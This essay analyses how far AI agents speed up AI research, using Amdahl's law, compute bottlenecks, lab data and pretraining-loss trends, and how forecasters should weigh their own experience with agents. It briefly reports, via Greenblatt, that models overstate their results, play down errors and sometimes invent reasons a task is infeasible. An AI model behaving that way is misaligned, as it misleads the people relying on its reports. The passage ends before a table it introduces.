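Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain when only part of a job speeds up. Say a project used to take one unit of time, and agents make a fraction p of the work s times faster. The work they don't help with still takes 1 − p. The work they do help with used to take p and now takes p/s. The whole project now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so it is

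1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as before.

If coding took up 40% of a project and an agent makes it ten times faster, p is 0.4 and s is 10. The project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, which makes it 1.56 times as fast. With an agent that coded a hundred times faster, the project would be only 1.66 times as fast. Even instant coding would limit the speedup to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, because the other 60% of the work would take just as long. An engineer would notice a huge difference between the two agents, but the project would finish only slightly sooner with the faster one.

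That calculation covers only people's own work. Experiments also need chips, so a lab's output depends on at least two inputs. A simple way to model this is

output = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but tripling labour alone multiplies it by only √3, or 1.73. In the coding example, an agent that makes coding ten times faster makes labour 1.56 times as productive, so the imaginary lab's research output rises by a factor of √1.56, or 1.25.

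These numbers are illustrative. At a real lab, p and s vary between projects. The exponents of 0.5 are a convenient assumption. The formula also assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of labour and chips, extra labour would achieve nothing once all the chips were busy.

Kwa tests a similarly strict assumption on coding. Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding, and every hour of other work required what was then an hour's worth of code. Even if coding came to take no time, the researcher could do at most twice as much other work, and so would need at most twice as much code. Merged code at Anthropic rose eightfold, far above that limit. Either coding and other work aren't so rigidly tied together, or most of the extra code adds nothing to research.

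### Which tasks OpenAI's agents can finish

The size of p depends on which tasks agents can take over, and OpenAI has published the best data on that. It estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

A 46% success rate saves less than 46% of the time, because somebody has to check the results. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks, spends 20 minutes checking each one and redoes the failures by hand. At the March success rate, the 30 hours of work takes about 26 hours, a 1.14x speedup. At the October rate, it takes about 19.5 hours, a 1.54x speedup. The real gain is probably higher, since people can often rescue a failing task without starting again.

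The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Agents improved by more than the figures suggest if researchers grew more confident and handed over harder work, and by less if researchers learned which requests tend to fail and stopped making them. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which suggests the first explanation.

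Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for model-serving code. A lab can't simply put its average success rate into Amdahl's law, because the slower kind of work will hold up a project that needs both.

Longer tasks often need human intervention even when agents succeed. OpenAI doesn't say how long these interventions took, but even a short one can cause a long delay. If an agent gets stuck at two in the morning on a question that takes a minute to answer, it may wait until someone arrives at nine.

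OpenAI's September figures came from an AI classifier that judged whether each session had succeeded, and they excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in work such as interpreting an ambiguous experiment, where good judgement matters most. The figures therefore reflect tasks with a clear finish better than they reflect research as a whole. High-level planning, which rarely has a clear finish, was still a minimal share of what agents wrote in August.

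Benchmarks can greatly overstate what AI can do in a lab's own work. Technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI can do with 80% success inside OpenAI to the length implied by benchmark scores. The benchmark-based length was 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam attributes this to real work being far messier than the benchmarks. Code can also pass a benchmark's tests without being usable. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that recent agents wrote for a well-known software benchmark, even though they passed its tests.

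Researchers complain about similar problems in daily use. In *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes code written with AI as sloppier and less reliable than code that engineers write themselves. He also says that, more often than before, nobody, including the AI, fully understands how a piece of the code works. When models do analysis, he writes, they reason carelessly if answers are hard to check, and they tend to overstate their results and play down errors.

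Greenblatt thinks that poorly understood code is tolerable in much of AI research, because most experiments are small and fairly self-contained. Mistakes in analysis seem more harmful, since a wrong conclusion about which method works could lead a team to spend weeks on the wrong approach, whereas a bug might waste an afternoon.

### From 1.6x engineering to 1.2x progress

Greenblatt's post also gives one of the few explicit estimates of how faster individual work translates into overall AI progress. Greenblatt guessed that at the start of 2026, AI was as useful to engineers at the leading labs as working 1.4 times as fast would be. By April, the figure had reached 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic, and was probably much lower at Google DeepMind.

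The estimate is the speedup across all of engineers' work, including meetings and design, that would be worth as much to them as their AI tools, so it is close to a value gain. Greenblatt thought the speed gain on engineers' current tasks might be much higher, at 3x to 20x.

The Greenblatt estimate for AI progress overall was much lower, at 1.15x to 1.2x, for three reasons:

- Engineering is only part of the work that people do in AI research.
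- Research also needs computing power for experiments.
- Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The rest comes from using more computing power for training and spending more on data, which faster engineers do little to increase.

The two-input formula gives a similar result. If labour becomes 1.6 times as productive, research output rises by a factor of √1.6, or about 1.265. If algorithms supply 70% of progress and the other 30% continues as before, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 0.7 × 1.265 + 0.3, or about 1.19. This calculation is a reconstruction, not Greenblatt's own. It also treats engineering as all of a lab's labour, so accounting for other kinds of labour would lower the estimate.

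Greenblatt presented the numbers as best guesses, mostly without argument, and wrote them before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt revised the guess for Anthropic to about 1.75x for engineering and 1.55x for all research labour, with low confidence. Putting 1.55x into the same formula gives a progress gain of about 1.17x. Agents have improved a lot since the spring, so the same method would probably give a higher figure today.

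The engineering gain is difficult to measure directly, but a METR pilot avoids some of the problems with surveys. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same finetuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could inflate the result by choosing work that suits AI. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show the gain over having no AI. The task also has a clear numerical score, and agents do best on tasks of that kind.

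### What five lab researchers said about computing power

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the clearest version of the argument that computing power will hold progress back. In March 2024 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, while its supply of chips would keep growing at the usual rate.

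The researchers first considered how much faster a real project of theirs, one that had lasted at least a month, would have gone. Then they did the same for three, ten and thirty years of progress across the field. Their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 2 to 20 times, and they stressed how unsure they were.

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so adding much more labour wouldn't bring an enormous speedup. Another listed many things that researchers could improve, from a model's architecture to the selection of its training data, but pointed out that they would still need chips to test each change.

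These estimates imply that labour contributes less to progress than the two-input formula assumes. With an exponent of 0.5, 900 times the labour would make progress 30 times as fast. The researchers' range of 2 to 20 times implies an exponent on labour between about 0.10 and 0.44, so tripling labour would make progress 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast. The first tripling would probably speed up progress by more than this, because these exponents are averages over a 900-fold increase, and chips become scarcer relative to labour as labour grows.

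Five researchers recruited through personal contacts are a very small sample. Forethought thinks their views are most typical of people who expect fairly fast progress, so a broader group might have given lower estimates. The five were also asked in 2024 to imagine a fully automated company, before any of them could have watched agents do much research.

Events at OpenAI in August 2026 support the view that researchers have more ideas for experiments than chips to run them. OpenAI restricted work on its newest models, called Astra, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, but these may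 have been less valuable than the ones they had to give up.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has done the most to improve models in recent years, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

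### Can agents loosen the bottlenecks?

The share of work that agents speed up, p in Amdahl's law, may grow as agents take over the slow tasks too. That would speed up research far more than agents getting faster at the tasks they already do.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.7x |
| 60% | 1.7x | 2.2x | 2.5x |
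| 80% | 2.1x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 2.7x | 6.9x | 20x |

If a lab in the top row has agents that work ten times faster, making those agents instant adds very little, but extending them to 80% of the work more than doubles the lab's speed. The drop in attendance at OpenAI's office hours is a small example of agents taking on more of the work, since waiting for a colleague to fix broken infrastructure used to hold up experiments. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If those tasks turn out to be choosing directions and judging results, extending agents from 80% to 95% of the work could take much longer than getting to 80%.

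Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they can move to projects that benefit most from agents. Forethought's interviewees said that the time needed to write code limits small experiments, whereas computing power limits large ones. A team with agents could therefore run many more small experiments, and its real gain would be larger than the law predicts for the old mix of work. But part of the shift is towards low-value tasks that are now easy, so the gain is smaller than it feels to the researchers.

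The third reply is that better thinking can save computing power. Suppose 30% of a lab's experiments are useless because of bugs or poorly chosen questions, and agents halve that share. Useful computing power then rises from 70% to 85% of the total, which is like having 1.21 times as many chips. If labour also triples, output in the two-input formula rises by a factor of 1.91 instead of 1.73. OpenAI's agents do well at monitoring training runs, which saves computing power whenever they catch a failed run early. The task in METR's pilot also saves computing power, since a faster finetuning script leaves more chip time for other experiments.

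Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how large such savings could be. One suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could help enormously. Another said that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments, and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past ones. There is probably less to save on the largest runs, because teams usually find the bugs in small versions first.

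Small experiments can also mislead. One interviewee pointed out that training with human feedback might not improve models as small as GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A lab that tested the method only on small models could have abandoned it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If many important ideas work like this, labs can't replace large experiments with lots of small ones. Davidson nevertheless expects the effect to be small, given how AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress.

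Evidence from Anthropic has since persuaded Davidson that computing power hasn't yet been a hard limit. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that more labour had already made progress about twice as fast, even though computing power had not been growing any faster. This couldn't have happened if labour and chips had to grow together in fixed proportions. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips will start to matter later. The argument holds only if the extra labour caused the faster progress, and checking that requires looking at what labs produce.

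### Counting experiments

The simplest measure of output is the number of experiments. OpenAI's August record was for experiments per *active experimenter*, which can rise while the lab's total stays the same if fewer people run experiments.

Besides growth in computing power, a shift to smaller experiments could explain the record, because the same chips can run many small tests or a few large ones. The restrictions on Astra may have raised the count if the models that researchers switched to needed fewer chips per run. A higher count would not mean that a lab learned proportionally more, because it might learn less from fifty quick tests than from one large run that settles whether a method works at full scale.

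### Capability indices

Another approach is to measure the models that come out of the research. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, and OpenAI includes its own version among the outputs in its November report. An advantage of such an index is that useless code and pointless experiments don't raise it.

But the index had already sped up once before coding agents could have contributed much. Epoch AI found that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when labs started training reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Its separate analysis of four measures of AI ability found an acceleration in three. On the fourth, models had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setting that recent training hadn't focused on. A new training method can therefore produce a sharp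 acceleration on some measures without help from coding agents.

The same explanation might apply to Anthropic's faster progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 that now covers the 2026 data, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's index scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each lab's scores accelerated once. If reasoning had caused the first acceleration and agents the second, one might have expected two accelerations in the scores of the best models overall. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This doesn't rule out that agents helped at the same time.

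The conclusion also depends on how one draws the trend lines. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in several ways. One version that fits quite well shows a sudden jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, part of the improvement is a one-off gain from a bigger model. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its contributions improving later models, so today's scores partly reflect research that people did with weaker agents.

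METR had access to much more of the evidence when it wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. But METR reports that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to combine it.

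### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI released another measure, its models' pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. At each point it gives every possible token a probability, and the loss is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability a typical model assigned to the right token grew by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws,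 which describe how loss falls as labs use more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

Seven times faster improvement in loss doesn't mean seven times faster research. Suppose each year a lab's research produces ideas that would lower the loss by 0.05, but technical problems stop the lab from using any of them for two years. In the third year it fixes the problems and applies all three years' ideas at once. The loss falls by 0.15 that year after not falling at all in the first two, even though the research never sped up.

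Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) notes that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then have used the computing power it had built up to make several larger training runs in quick succession. According to gw, any claim about agents has to be more convincing than this explanation.

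The timing supports gw. The loss started to fall faster in February, but OpenAI says its median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of the year. Teams must also have done much of the work on a model released in February well before then. Widespread agent use is therefore very unlikely to have started the faster fall, though a few heavy users might have mattered early on, and agents may have helped to sustain it over the summer.

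Some also question the measurement itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, the loss barely changed while the models became far more capable.

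The loss was almost flat during the acceleration that ECI shows in 2024. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss data broke from their earlier trend while ECI and METR's index did not, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Researchers at METR hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. The benchmarks may also contribute to the mismatch. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

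Even if loss were measured perfectly, it would reflect several causes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. So a lab that buys better data can lower its loss even if its researchers work no faster. Agents might also help collect and clean data, but the loss wouldn't show whether they had.

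### How a lab could isolate the agents' contribution

Each of these measures shows how much changed, but not how much of the change came from agents, because chips, data and training methods changed at the same time. A lab could partly separate their effects by recording, for every improvement that went into a new model, who proposed it, who built it and how much computing power the tests used. METR has tried a small public version of this by classifying what people and agents contributed to NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such a record would show where agents took part, but not how much they sped up the research, since a person might have had the same idea a week later.

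A stronger test would randomly assign similar teams to newer or older agents for several months, give each team equal access to chips, and compare the improvements they found. This would be easier than taking agents away entirely, which many researchers would refuse. But half of the lab's teams would still have to work with worse tools while its competitors used their best ones.

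## How much should a forecaster learn from automating their own work?

Most researchers should change their forecasts only a little after seeing agents take over their coding, because this would probably have happened whether or not research automation was close. Seeing an agent choose a good research question would be much stronger evidence, but few people have seen that. Researchers with the same experience can also reasonably draw different conclusions, depending on how they think coding relates to the rest of research.

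### What makes an observation strong evidence

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a forecast, a researcher multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that research automation will arrive within five years. The researcher then notices that agents write nearly all of the researcher's code. Suppose the chance of seeing this is 0.95 if automation is less than five years away and 0.7 if it is further off. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these chances, about 1.36, raises them to 0.34, which is a probability of about 25%.

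Suppose that an agent chose a research project, completed it and improved a frontier model with the result. If the chance of seeing this is 0.5 when automation is near and 0.1 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 5, which raises the odds to 1.25 and the probability to about 56%. All these inputs are invented to show the method, and a forecaster would have to supply their own.

The observation about code is weak evidence because of the 0.7, however impressive the code is. The opposite observation would have been stronger evidence. On the same inputs, a researcher who used good agents properly and found that they couldn't write most of the code should lower their forecast from 20% to 4%. Each observation should also be counted only once, so a researcher who already knew that agents wrote their code when they settled on 20% shouldn't raise the figure after another month of the same.

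The inputs depend on how someone thinks research works. Participant 1, a lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues, said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". Anyone who believes this should think agents are unlikely to be writing nearly all the code if research automation is still more than five years off. If they put the chance of that at 0.3 instead of 0.7, seeing agents write nearly all the code raises their forecast from 20% to 44%. Two colleagues with the same tools and the same starting forecast could end up 19 percentage points apart, and using agents more wouldn't settle their disagreement.

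### Delegated tasks are not a fair sample of the job

Heavy users mostly see how agents do on the tasks they delegate. Anthropic found in 2025 that its engineers tended to delegate work that was boring, low-stakes or easy to verify. Delegating this way is sensible, but it makes the agent's record look better than it would over the whole job. The table illustrates this, again with invented numbers.

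| Kind of work | Tasks in the job | Agent's success rate | Tasks delegated | Successes among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code | 50 | 80% | 45 | 36 |
| Analysing messy results | 30 | 40% | 5 | 2 |
| Choosing and judging projects | 20 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100 | 54% | 50 | 38 |

The user sees 38 successes in 50 attempts, or 76%, although the agent would succeed at only 54% of the job.

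The same selection can hide progress. Suppose that a year later the agent's success rates are 90%, 60% and 15%, and the user has grown bolder and delegates 48, 25 and 5 tasks of the three kinds. About 59 of those 78 tasks succeed, which is still 76%. The agent's success rate over the whole job has risen from 54% to 66%, but a user who looked only at delegated tasks would see no change in the success rate. The increase from 50 delegated tasks to 78 is a better sign of progress.

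Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* suggests avoiding this problem by sampling at random from the tasks that people at a company would have done in 2024, before they shifted towards work that suits AI. Greenblatt guessed in April 2026 that on randomly sampled engineering tasks at Anthropic, weighted by value, the best internal model matched a typical engineer at tasks of about five hours. On tasks that were cheap and easy to verify, AI could often do work that would take the best experts months. Agents have improved since, but the size of this gap shows how much a user's impression can depend on which tasks they try.

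A heavy user's success with coding agents also depends partly on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. When an expert's agent finishes a hard task, the expert's well-chosen instructions may be part of the reason, and automated research would have to work without them.

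### Code gives quick answers and research questions don't

In Field and colleagues' interviews, fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was mainly in telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce plenty of ideas. Participant 17, a doctoral student, argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their training data.

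A user will also find it much harder to learn whether an agent has this skill. They can watch an agent attempt a dozen coding tasks in a day and run the tests on each. But if a project takes three months to show whether it was worth doing, and a researcher lets an agent choose one project at a time, a dozen results take three years. Even those results could mislead, because an agent whose choices pay off 30% of the time would have at least six successes in 12 about one time in eight, and could then be mistaken for an agent that is right half the time.

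A year of heavy use can therefore leave someone with a well-founded opinion of agents as programmers but almost no evidence about the agents' research judgement. Being confident about the first may make them overconfident about the second. In *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015), Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer call a learning environment "kind" when the situation in which people gather information closely matches the one in which they use it, and "wicked" when the two differ. Daily work with agents is a fairly kind environment for predicting whether an agent will fix the next bug, but a wicked one for predicting when labs will stop needing people to choose projects.

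### Colleagues with the same tools are not independent witnesses

Colleagues who use the same model on the same codebase are largely reporting the same fact when they say that agents write nearly all their code. If five of them say so, a 20% forecast should rise to somewhere close to the 25% that one report justifies. Multiplying the odds by 1.36 for each of the five reports would raise it to about 54%, which would be right only if the reports were independent once we know whether automation is near.

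The same applies to averages. If the errors in n people's estimates have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 20 engineers and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Asking 20 more engineers at the same lab would hardly help, but one well-informed person who uses different models for a different kind of research might.

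Researchers add to the overlap by talking to one another. Participants in Field and colleagues' study generally reported that their colleagues and organisations held similar views to their own. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommends collecting each person's judgement confidentially before any group discussion, and in *Beware the ‘inside view’* he describes doing this with a team of his own. A lab could do the same with forecasts of research automation, although this couldn't undo the effect of years of earlier conversations.

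Rumours need a further discount because impressive stories spread easily. Suppose a true account of the agent that chose and completed a valuable project would certainly reach the forecaster, but that if no agent has done this, there is still a 20% chance of hearing an exaggerated account that one has. The chance of hearing the story is then 0.6 if automation is near and 0.28 if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is about 2.1 instead of 5, so hearing the story raises the forecast from 20% to 35% instead of 56%. The early claims about Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic followed up turned out to be overstated.

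### What heavy users notice

Heavy users still know things that are hard to learn from published scores. For example, they may see why an agent failed a task. Greenblatt describes agents on very long tasks becoming convinced of something false, such as that a goal is impossible, and giving their subagents overly specific instructions based on guesses. Sometimes an agent gives up and invents a reason why the task isn't feasible.

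These details matter to a forecast because some failures look much easier to fix than others. Greenblatt says that adding a person can help substantially even if they know little about the task, because they notice that something has gone wrong and correct it. A better monitoring system might soon handle the failures such a person can correct, but failures that only a senior researcher can see are probably harder to fix.

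Practice also makes a user's failures more informative. Suppose an agent fails at a well-defined research task. With an inexperienced user, the failure might have a probability of 0.5 if automation is near and 0.7 if it isn't, since the user may have explained the task badly. That failure lowers a 20% forecast that automation is near only to 15%. With an expert user and the newest model, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.7, and the forecast falls to about 7%.

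Successes, by contrast, are often more informative when the user is a beginner. A beginner who gives vague instructions and still gets back a sound experiment has seen the agent manage with little help. An expert who gets the same result after writing two pages of guidance has learned less about whether the agent could work without people. This is one reason a lab might learn a lot from giving its agents to newcomers.

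### Why the trend may tell more than the level

Someone who has used every major model for two years can compare them on the same job. This is useful partly because a consistent bias cancels out. If a user always thinks agents can do tasks twice as long as they really can, every estimate is too high, but the ratio between one model and the next is still right.

When a target is several doublings away, an error about the pace of progress can shift a forecast more than quite a large error about current ability. In the late summer of 2025, Participant 1 assumed that the length of tasks that agents could complete half the time would double every four months. The researcher thought it might take "another five doublings" to reach 40 hours, which would mean about 20 months, or spring 2027. If the starting level had really been half as high, agents would need one more doubling, which would delay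 the date by four months. A doubling time of eight months would delay it by 20 months, to around the end of 2028.

Agents' current ability is also weak evidence of how soon research will be automated. If agents can do a day's work unaided, research automation could still be two years away or twenty. Knowing that a year ago they could manage only an hour narrows that range, at least for similar work. Anthropic's survey of its users suggests that heavy users differ from others more in how much they think AI can do now than in how fast they expect it to improve, so many of them may be making little use of the progress they have seen.

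Impressions of a trend have their own biases. Users get better at working with agents while the agents improve, and may attribute both gains to the model. They also give each new model different work. Rerunning a dozen old tasks, with the original instructions, on every new model would remove most of these biases. The old tasks will eventually become too easy to distinguish between models, so the user would have to add harder ones before that happens.

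AI's research judgement may also improve at a different rate from its coding. Greenblatt thought that in 2025 AI had improved mostly at skills that suit reinforcement learning, and not much at work that is very hard to verify, such as original forecasts about AI itself. But because the models then in development relied more on better pretraining, he expected them to bring especially large gains in skills that reinforcement learning helps less. A user who extrapolated from 2025 could have predicted too much progress or too little, depending on which kind of work they had been watching.

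### What psychologists know about learning from experience

Psychologists have studied how people's choices differ when they learn the odds by experience instead of reading them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between simple gambles. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its payoffs before choosing one for real money.

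One choice was between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. Another choice was between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of those who sampled. In both cases, the students who learned by experience chose as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight.

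The main reason was that the students didn't sample much. The median student took 15 draws per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. Students also seemed to give more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws correctly predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

Fox and Hadar argued in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* (2006) that these small samples, not mistakes in handling them, caused almost the whole effect. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) later pooled more than 70,000 choices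 by over 6,000 people. It found that small samples were the largest cause, but that a gap remained even when sampling error had almost disappeared.

For coding agents, this research counts partly in favour of heavy users, because light users are more likely to be complacent about rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake in one task out of 50. Someone who has delegated 30 tasks has a 55% chance of never having seen such a mistake, while someone who has delegated 300 has almost certainly seen at least one, provided the mistakes are visible.

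However, more use doesn't help with tasks that people never delegate. A heavy user is like a student who presses one button hundreds of times and hardly touches the other. If Fox and Hadar are right, the remedy is to delegate the neglected tasks too, and there is less reason to doubt the user's memory of the tasks they already delegate. This applies only when people can see the outcomes. The students saw every payoff, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and they guessed badly.

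The comparison has limits. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) points out that most of these experiments use a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and get numerical feedback. An engineer's feedback mixes test results, colleagues' comments and bugs that appear weeks later. The odds an engineer faces also change whenever a lab releases a new model. Giving more weight to recent outcomes did not help the students, whose gambles stayed the same, but it makes good sense for someone judging a technology that improves every few months.

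### The inside view and the outside view

A person who forecasts from the details of their own project is taking what psychologists call the inside view. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that forecasters who take the inside view are too optimistic because they anchor on plans and scenarios and ignore past statistics.

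Their best-known example is a team that Kahneman led in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on decision-making. According to the passage reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, members estimated after about a year of good progress that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took about eight more years. The expert had known the other teams' history but hadn't thought of it when making his own estimate.

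Kahneman later explained that the team had extrapolated from the chapters it wrote first, which were easier than the others. Researchers who automate their own work also tend to begin with the easiest parts, so if agents took over half of someone's tasks in a year, the other half may take longer. And researchers at a frontier lab are often predicting the success of their employer's project, as Kahneman's team was.

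The outside view works best when there are many finished cases to compare. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first practical use of such comparisons in project management, with an emphasis on transport. Collins writes in *The outside view* that planners have since used the method for London's Crossrail. Railway planners can look up the costs of dozens of earlier projects, but research automation has no earlier case to consult. A forecaster might compare it with the automation of other skilled jobs, earlier AI milestones or past promises about AI, and these could suggest very different dates. Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside view in the curriculum case "surely a fluke", though he thought a well-chosen comparison would usually give a forecast of roughly the right size.

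*Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use "inside view" and "outside view" in several related senses, and cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 proposal to replace them with clearer terms. For example, an engineer who extends the trend across the last five models combines first-hand experience with past statistics, so it isn't obvious which view that is. It is more useful to ask which past cases a forecast relies on, and how the next stage of research automation might differ from them.

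### What light users know and don't know

Light users' doubts deserve the same scrutiny, because many of their impressions are out of date. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026, so someone who gave up on agents in the spring probably remembers a much weaker tool. A light user may also have tried a cheaper model, not given it access to the right files, and stopped after the first bad answer.

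People who have barely used agents also choose which tasks to try. Someone who wants to know whether AI can "really" do research may test it once on their hardest problem, see it fail and conclude that nothing important has changed. That test is as unrepresentative as a heavy user's routine code. Light users also have no trend of their own to extrapolate, so they have to rely on published measurements or other people's accounts.

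But light users often know more about the parts of research that are hard to check. A professor may have spent 20 years choosing questions, watching students pursue them and finding out much later which were worth the effort. Participant 17 pointed out that in drug discovery, researchers may need months or years of laboratory work to show that an idea was right. Such experience gives a forecaster a good deal of evidence about the work agents would have to do, though little about whether they can do it.

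A forecast of research automation depends on how fast agents are improving and how much difficult work is left. Lab engineers are better placed to judge the rate of improvement, while senior researchers, at labs or universities, are probably better placed to judge the remaining work. However, academics in fields where experiments are slow may overestimate the difficulty of AI research, where many experiments produce results within days.

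### Which observations to look for

Field and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds. Coding milestones came up most often. Participant 12, for example, suggested a model that could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Such milestones have lost much of their force now that agents write most of the new code at several companies while people still direct the research. Other suggestions would still tell us a lot:

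- An AI system trains a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely by itself, even if it can't do so reliably.
- An AI system proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters.
- Models get better at judging research ideas in an area they weren't trained on.

Most people will never see the first two at work, but they can look for smaller versions. The table compares some possible observations, using invented probabilities and a starting forecast of 20%. The last column applies to someone who ran a fair test and got the opposite result.

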